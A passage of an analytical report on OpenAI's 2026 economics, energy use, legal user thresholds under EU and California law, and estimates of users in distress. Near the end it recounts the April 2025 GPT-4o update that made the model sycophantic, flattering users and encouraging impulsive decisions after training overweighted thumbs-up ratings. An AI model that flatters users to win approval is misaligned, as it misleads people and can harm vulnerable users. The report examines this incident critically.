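With a = 0.8, each pass produces 3.4 tokens instead of one. Raising a to 0.88 gives 3.9 tokens, about 17 percent more. OpenAI has not published its acceptance rates, but the example shows how a modestly better draft model could produce a gain like the one Friar reported. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model.

The day before Friar's post, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20 percent, but left Sol's price unchanged. TechSpot lists the old and new prices.

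| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.00, cut to $0.20 | $6.00, cut to $1.20 |
| Terra | $2.50, cut to $2.00 | $15.00, cut to $12.00 |
| Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the price cuts as passing on efficiency gains. That is plausible for Terra, but the two published gains are much too small to explain Luna's cut. Even if both applied in full to every part of serving Luna, they would reduce costs by about 30 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). The new price would then cover the cost of serving Luna only if, before the gains, that cost had been less than 29 percent of the original price.

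OpenAI may have started with a very high profit margin on Luna, made other savings that it did not quantify, or accepted a loss to win customers. Competition probably contributed to the price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that they came three weeks after the launch, whereas such cuts often take months, and that cheaper Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

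Friar argues that customers should look at the cost of a successful result instead of the price of a token. Suppose an attempt at a task costs $1 on a large model that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 4 cents on a small one that succeeds half the time. If an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs $6.67 with the large model and $10.08 with the small one. Without the checking, the small model would be far cheaper.

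Better software around a model can also reduce the cost of a result. Friar reports that changing how Sol keeps its reasoning and manages its history, without changing the model itself, raised its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

### Electricity

In mid-2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per message, answering them would have used 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 35 megawatts. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity OpenAI had in 2025. Training, research, the API and spare capacity for busy periods presumably accounted for most of the rest, though Altman's figure may also be incomplete.

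Altman did not explain how OpenAI arrived at the figure or which equipment it covered. However, Bahi found five independent estimates, including Altman's, for ordinary chat answers on large services, and they range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. Altman's figure was therefore reasonable for a short answer in 2025, but it is too low for the average task in 2026 because people now use ChatGPT for more demanding work.

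Bahi's October 2026 database gives typical values for different tasks.

| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Range of estimates | Compared with a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 times |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 times |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 times |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 times |
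| One agent task | 150 | 60–290 | 440 times |
| A programmer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 times |

By these values, a programmer's day with coding agents uses about as much energy as 250 average ChatGPT users do in a week, at 25 short messages each.

Reasoning models use more energy because they write out intermediate steps, most of which the user doesn't see. In the tests in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, extended reasoning increased the number of tokens per problem by 21 to 75 percent but changed the energy per token by less than 1 percent. In the same tests, a single agent working step by step used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, because it could not share its chips with other requests and the chips sat idle while it waited for its tools. OpenAI runs many agents at once, so its gap should be much smaller.

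The figures for agents are the least certain in Bahi's database. They come from two people's records of their own coding work, combined with estimates of energy per token. No company has published measurements for its best agents, and *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, calls agents' energy use "largely unexplored".

An agent's energy use is much closer to a chatbot's when both do the same job. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites a study by Panigrahy and Tyagi that measured energy per successful result, including the energy used in failed attempts. Agents used about four times as much energy as a single call to the model on the same tasks, but less than a single call when a tool made it unnecessary for the model to write a long text. The factor of 440 is much larger mainly because people give agents longer jobs.

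The rough calculation below, for autumn 2026, shows how much the mix of uses matters. It uses OpenAI's reported figures of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, 1.5 billion images a week and 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex. It assumes that each ChatGPT user still sends 25 messages a week, that a tenth of the messages need reasoning, and that each Work or Codex user assigns five tasks a week.

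| Use | Volume per week | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 27 billion | 55 MW |
| Reasoning answers | 3 billion | 84 MW |
| Images | 1.5 billion | 11 MW |
| Agent tasks | 175 million | 156 MW |

The total is roughly 300 megawatts, more than eight times the 2025 figure, although the number of users has grown by only about 70 percent. In this calculation, agent users are about 3 percent of users but account for half the electricity. More efficient chips and software would lower the total. Google, for instance, reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

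### Margins and losses

OpenAI lost money in 2025 mostly because of research. It spent $34 billion that year, including about $19 billion on research, according to audited accounts first published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Its cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, TechSpot reported, which was less than a quarter of total spending. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development, mostly computing, and $6 billion towards the cost of revenue.

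On these accounts, OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 43 percent in 2025. Sacra gives 33 percent and puts the cost of running the models at $8.4 billion, more than all the direct costs in the accounts. The accounts may include part of the cost of serving free users under another heading, such as marketing.

OpenAI's internal "compute margin" looked much better, reaching 70 percent in October 2025, up from 52 percent at the end of 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. It counts only the cost of running models for paying users, so it leaves out more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's users.

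PitchBook (2026) estimates that serving 910 million non-paying users costs about $2.9 billion, or $3.20 each, presumably per year. By early December, advertising was bringing in about $2.70 a year per non-paying user, which nearly covers the cost of the free service if PitchBook's estimate is right and still applies. But PitchBook's count of non-payers is slightly too high, because ChatGPT had only about 905 million weekly users in total in early 2026. Heavier use may also have raised the cost since the estimate.

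OpenAI's gross margin was 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Direct costs were therefore about $3.5 billion, or an annualized $15 for each weekly ChatGPT user. That average includes the API and business products, so an ordinary free user costs much less. At the first-quarter rate, direct costs would total $13.9 billion for the year, close to the $14.1 billion that Sacra reports as OpenAI's projected cost of running its models in 2026. OpenAI will probably exceed that projection because its business grew so much in the summer.

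The company's total losses have kept growing too. The adjusted loss in the table excludes employees' share pay. The first-quarter figure is calculated from the margin in The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. The third-quarter loss including share pay is the adjusted loss plus the $2.6 billion reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Wall Street Journal report.

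| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | Loss including share pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $1.22 | $9.3 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 | $12.3 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 | About $13.5 billion |

OpenAI's costs, excluding pay in shares, were about $12.7 billion in the first quarter, $16.8 billion in the second and $20.9 billion in the third, based on adding its adjusted loss to its revenue. Costs rose by roughly $4.1 billion in both the second and third quarters, although revenue grew more than three times as much in the third as in the second. Costs seem to depend more on how fast OpenAI expands its research and data centres than on how many customers it gains in a quarter.

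The company can afford these losses for now. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of the first quarter and used $3.7 billion in cash that quarter, much less than its operating loss. But it expects to use about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, according to Rolfes. On those projections, it would run out of cash in the second half of 2027 without new funding.

### Computing capacity

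In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had secured 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specifies that this was capacity under signed contracts. Much less capacity was running. The most advanced site in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in one version of an article that the site was operating at 0.6 gigawatts, but another version, *OpenAI Stargate*, gives 0.3.

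Power and cooling faults took the Stargate data center in Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter, and two buildings due in March 2026 were still not running in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI has also paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

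OpenAI also hopes to generate more tokens per watt with Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running models, which it plans to start using by the end of 2026. In September Friar wrote that the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems it was tested against. The comparison used peak output, the chips' rated power and three public models, so the gain on OpenAI's own models in daily use could differ.

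### Does the cycle work?

In the cycle Friar describes, lower costs bring more use, revenue and investment, and there is good evidence that the investment lowers costs again. Gross and compute margins have both improved even though OpenAI has cut prices. Published prices show the same trend. OpenAI claims that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6 percent of the cost per task.

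The effect of the lower prices on use is less clear. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent in the quarter of the price cuts, and Dina reported that Bloomberg partly credited the cuts. 金融界 adds that some businesses switched to OpenAI looking for a cheaper alternative to Claude. But OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra that quarter and has not published how use of Luna changed. After an 80 percent price cut, revenue from Luna stays the same only if customers buy five times as many tokens.

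In January, Friar argued that revenue follows computing capacity, since both had grown roughly tenfold from 2023 to 2025. Annualised revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. That is consistent with her argument, but three data points are too few to tell whether capacity produced the revenue or demand led OpenAI to build capacity. The steady ratio also suggests that efficiency gains did not raise revenue per gigawatt. Lower prices, heavier use and more research may have offset them.

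OpenAI's revenue does not yet pay for its investment. In the third quarter, the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, excluding stock-based compensation, and investors covered the difference. Friar acknowledges that private capital and commercial partnerships help fund the growth, so that growth depends on investors' confidence as well as on customers.

Use could also grow faster than costs fall. The total cost of serving users is the number of users times the average use per person times the cost per unit of use. If the number of users grows by 20 percent and the unit cost falls by 30 percent, the total rises if use per person grows by more than 19 percent. If everyone's use grew by 50 percent, as Friar reports for people's first six months, the total would rise by 26 percent.

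Agents could have a larger effect. If one message in fifty became an agent task like the example above, which cost about 60 times as much as a short question, the average cost per message would more than double. In a more extreme case, Bahi calculates that if a billion people each assigned ten agent tasks a day, the tasks would use about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power projected for all the world's data centres in 2026.

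API customers pay more when they use more, but individual users pay a fixed monthly fee or nothing. At API prices, 23 of those 86-cent tasks would use up a $20 subscription. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its API prices, and the company can limit use with credits, but TechSpot notes that heavy use can make flat-rate subscriptions unprofitable.

The cycle could also break if demand falls short after OpenAI has committed to new data centres. According to index.vn, The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets and that executives worried about paying for future computing contracts. If costs rise by another $4.1 billion in the fourth quarter and quarterly revenue stays at its autumn level of about $12.5 billion, the adjusted operating loss will grow to about the same amount as revenue.

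## What the number of users means for legal duties and rare harms

Some laws in the European Union and California apply only to online services above a certain size, so OpenAI's legal duties depend partly on how many people use ChatGPT. The number of users also affects how many people a rare problem harms. If a service has a billion users, a problem that affects one in a thousand of them affects a million people.

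### The European threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, must adjust this threshold if the population changes by 5 percent or more, according to the article reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

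The law's term for a user is "active recipient". For a search engine, this means someone who has submitted a query and seen indexed information in response, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). At least every six months, companies must publish their average monthly number of active recipients over the previous six months.

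Under the European Commission's guidance, people who aren't signed in count as users, and a company may leave out any bots it can identify. Someone who uses both a phone and a laptop should count once where possible. But the Commission adds that the law doesn't allow companies to track people to find duplicates, so OpenAI's European figure probably includes some people twice, as its global figure does.

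OpenAI publishes a European user count only for ChatGPT search, which looks up information on the web. Search Engine Land reported the first two figures in the table, and the latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Six months to | Average monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
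| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The averaging delays when a fast-growing service crosses the threshold. In March 2025 ChatGPT search was officially still below 45 million European users, but if its use grew steadily at the rate that the first two figures imply, it had about 66 million in March alone.

This count also depends on the design of the product. Between March 2025 and September 2026, the European search count rose 4.5-fold, while ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide rose 2.4-fold. Europe may have grown faster than other regions, but the legal count can also rise without any new users if OpenAI makes ChatGPT search the web more often.

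### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The extra duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, even if it has already passed 45 million users. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, 11 months after the end of the first period in which its average was above the threshold. In April the Commission was still assessing the case (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

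The delay is understandable, since EU legislators finished the DSA about six weeks before ChatGPT's launch and did not write it with chatbots in mind. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall arguing in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it had access to the web. The Commission has now designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it is the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules.

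OpenAI has until January 2027, four months after notification, to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will then have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections or users' mental well-being. Independent auditors will check its compliance.

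OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable record of its advertisements, soon after announcing ChatGPT advertising across Europe. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to data that is already public on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the same kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

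It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because some uses, such as proofreading a letter, don't involve searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The Commission has not settled the question. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but left out private messaging, so it could take a narrow view of ChatGPT as well.

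OpenAI is unlikely to lose enough users to end the designation. The Commission withdraws a designation only after a service has stayed below the threshold for a full year, and ChatGPT search would have to lose about three-quarters of its European users to fall below it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the most powerful technology companies treat competitors and customers. It covers search engines but has no category for generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the European Commission might now apply it to ChatGPT as a search engine, though OpenAI would have to meet a more demanding test.

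### California's threshold of one million

California's AI Transparency Act has a much lower threshold. According to the text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, it applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. Those users don't have to be Californians. ChatGPT has so many users that the exact count doesn't affect whether it meets the threshold.

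The main duties took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than legislators originally planned. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) explains that companies must embed a machine-readable marker in the media their systems generate, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a public tool for detecting such media.

These duties cover images, video and audio but not text, as the National Law Review notes. They therefore don't apply to most of what ChatGPT produces. The requirements may also change. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers were already considering rewriting several of them when the law took effect.

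### Legal counts and the global total

The table compares the two legal counts with the figure OpenAI uses in its announcements.

| | OpenAI's global total | EU count | California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | More than 1.2 billion | 185.6 million | More than 1 million needed |
| Period | One week | One month, averaged over six | One month |
| Where the users are | Anywhere | The EU | Apparently anywhere |
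| Who counts | Probably anyone who sends a message | Anyone who submits a query and sees indexed results | Any visitor or user |
| Who chose the method | OpenAI | EU legislators | California legislators |

If a woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT to improve a covering letter, she counts towards the global total of 1.2 billion users but not the EU total, because she saw no search results. If she later asks about train strikes and ChatGPT looks them up, she counts towards both. A man in São Paulo who asks the same question counts only towards the global total because he is outside the EU.

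Dividing 185.6 million by 1.2 billion therefore doesn't give Europe's share of ChatGPT users. OpenAI warns against using the European figure for anything except compliance with the DSA. But the law fixes the length of the European figure's averaging period, so OpenAI can't raise that figure much by picking a good week, which is an advantage over the headline total.

### OpenAI's estimates of conversations about distress

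In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three serious problems in a given week. The table lists these rates, and its last two columns apply them to larger numbers of users.

| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 1 billion users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
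| Psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent, stated explicitly | 0.15% | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. At a billion users, the total is between 1.5 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 3.7 million, if they don't overlap at all.

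To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote guides to the signs of each problem and had mental health clinicians review its definitions. It then used a detection system to look for those signs in real conversations. For emotional attachment, the guide distinguishes ordinary friendly use from signs that someone is neglecting relationships, obligations or their own well-being.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.01 percent of messages contain such signs of psychosis or mania. If the average user sends about 25 messages a week, as in mid-2025, that is three or four such messages a week for each affected user. The rates are heavily rounded, so the real number could easily be two or five.

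#### Detection errors

Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms when what it detects is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where a good test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If p is the true share of users with a problem, s the share of them that the system detects, and f the share of other users it flags by mistake, then:

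share of users flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 0.1 percent of a billion users, or one million people, are discussing suicidal plans, and that the system detects 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. It would flag 800,000 people correctly and about 700,000 by mistake, which is about 1.5 million people, or 0.15 percent of users. That share would match OpenAI's estimate, but the true number would be a third lower.

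The estimate could also be too low. If the system made no false alarms but missed half the real cases, a flagged share of 0.15 percent would mean three million people were affected. OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates or say whether it had corrected its estimates for them. It did warn that the numbers "may change materially" as its methods improve.

#### Old rates and new users

The rates are more than a year old. When OpenAI published them, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the rates worked out to roughly 560,000 people a week with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The higher numbers in the table assume that the rates stayed the same while ChatGPT gained 400 million users. The rates may have changed, because the newer users differ in age and country from the earlier ones.

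OpenAI published updates on this work in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*) and May 2026 (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*), but neither contains new rates.

Weekly rates also do not show how many people are affected over a year. For suicidal planning, the total could be from 1.5 million, if the same people show signs of it every week, to 78 million, if different people do each week. OpenAI has not published the data needed to narrow this range.

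#### The missing comparison

None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Mental illness is common, so any service with a billion users will have many who are unwell. To find out whether ChatGPT users are worse off than other people, researchers would need to compare their rate of a given problem with the rate among similar people who don't use it, over the same length of time.

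The usual statistics in news coverage don't provide this. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a finding that 23.4 percent of American adults had a mental illness in the past year. That figure includes every kind of mental illness, even mild ones, while OpenAI's rates cover a single week and only acute signs that people revealed in conversation.

An annual rate, even for the same problem, would not show whether OpenAI's weekly figure is high or low, because that also depends on how long episodes last. Suppose 1 percent of a population makes suicidal plans at some point in a year. If each episode lasts a week, about 0.02 percent of people are affected in an average week. If each lasts all year, the weekly rate is 1 percent. OpenAI's 0.15 percent would be far above the first figure and far below the second.

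A higher rate among ChatGPT users would not prove that it harms them either, because people in distress may seek it out. EMARKETER also cites a survey of 499 American adults with mental health conditions who had used chatbots, almost half of them for mental health support. To separate that effect from harm, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using ChatGPT and compare them with similar people who never used it.

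Families and users have brought lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on mental health, and a California court has combined several of them into one proceeding. Evidence from individual cases may show what happened to particular people, but it can't show how common such harm is among all users.

### One update for hundreds of millions of people

ChatGPT runs in data centres, so users get a new standard model without installing anything or choosing to switch. A flaw in the model can therefore affect a large share of users within days.

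This happened on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger, negative emotions and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which acknowledges a possible risk to users' mental health.

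OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update on 28 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The next day Altman wrote that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its models. In one stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). People often like an answer that agrees with them, even when it is bad advice, so the model learned to please them.

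Such mistakes are more serious in a shared model than in an individual adviser. A doctor who becomes too eager to please affects only their own patients. If a ChatGPT update led one user in 10,000 to make a harmful decision in a week, that would be 50,000 people with 500 million weekly users, and 120,000 with 1.2 billion.

Nobody knows how many people the April update harmed. OpenAI's investigators initially looked for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company's published rates date from six months after the update, and it has released none from before April 2025 for comparison.

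### What OpenAI changed after the April update

OpenAI promised to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company also concluded that it should test for personality problems as it does for other safety risks. Previously, OpenAI had treated a model's personality more as a matter of taste.

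In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It also updated GPT-5, by then its default model, and estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65 to 80 percent less common in the three kinds of sensitive conversation. A correction reaches users as quickly as a mistake does, so an improvement of that size could help a very large number of people.

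In OpenAI's automated scoring of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model followed the guidelines 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that error rates on its new mental health and emotional reliance tests don't represent ordinary use, because the company built them, like its existing tests, around cases that its models handled badly. The score therefore doesn't mean that 9 percent of people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT get a bad answer.

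Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. In up to 29 percent of cases, the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI differed on whether a reply was desirable, Platformer noted. A helpline number may be better than nothing, but people can easily ignore it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to make it easier to reach a professional or an emergency contact. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted person for the company to notify if they might need support.

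The May 2026 changes address warning signs that emerge gradually. A message may look harmless until it is read alongside a conversation from the week before. ChatGPT can now keep short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations for a limited time and use them when there is a serious concern. OpenAI says the share of safe replies rose by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting level, so the share could have risen from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90.

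All these results come from OpenAI's own tests and data. Approved outside researchers could check some of them from January 2027, when its designation under the DSA will let them request data on risks to mental well-being. But most conversations about distress probably don't involve a web search, so the researchers' access may depend on whether the Commission treats the chat function as part of the designated service.
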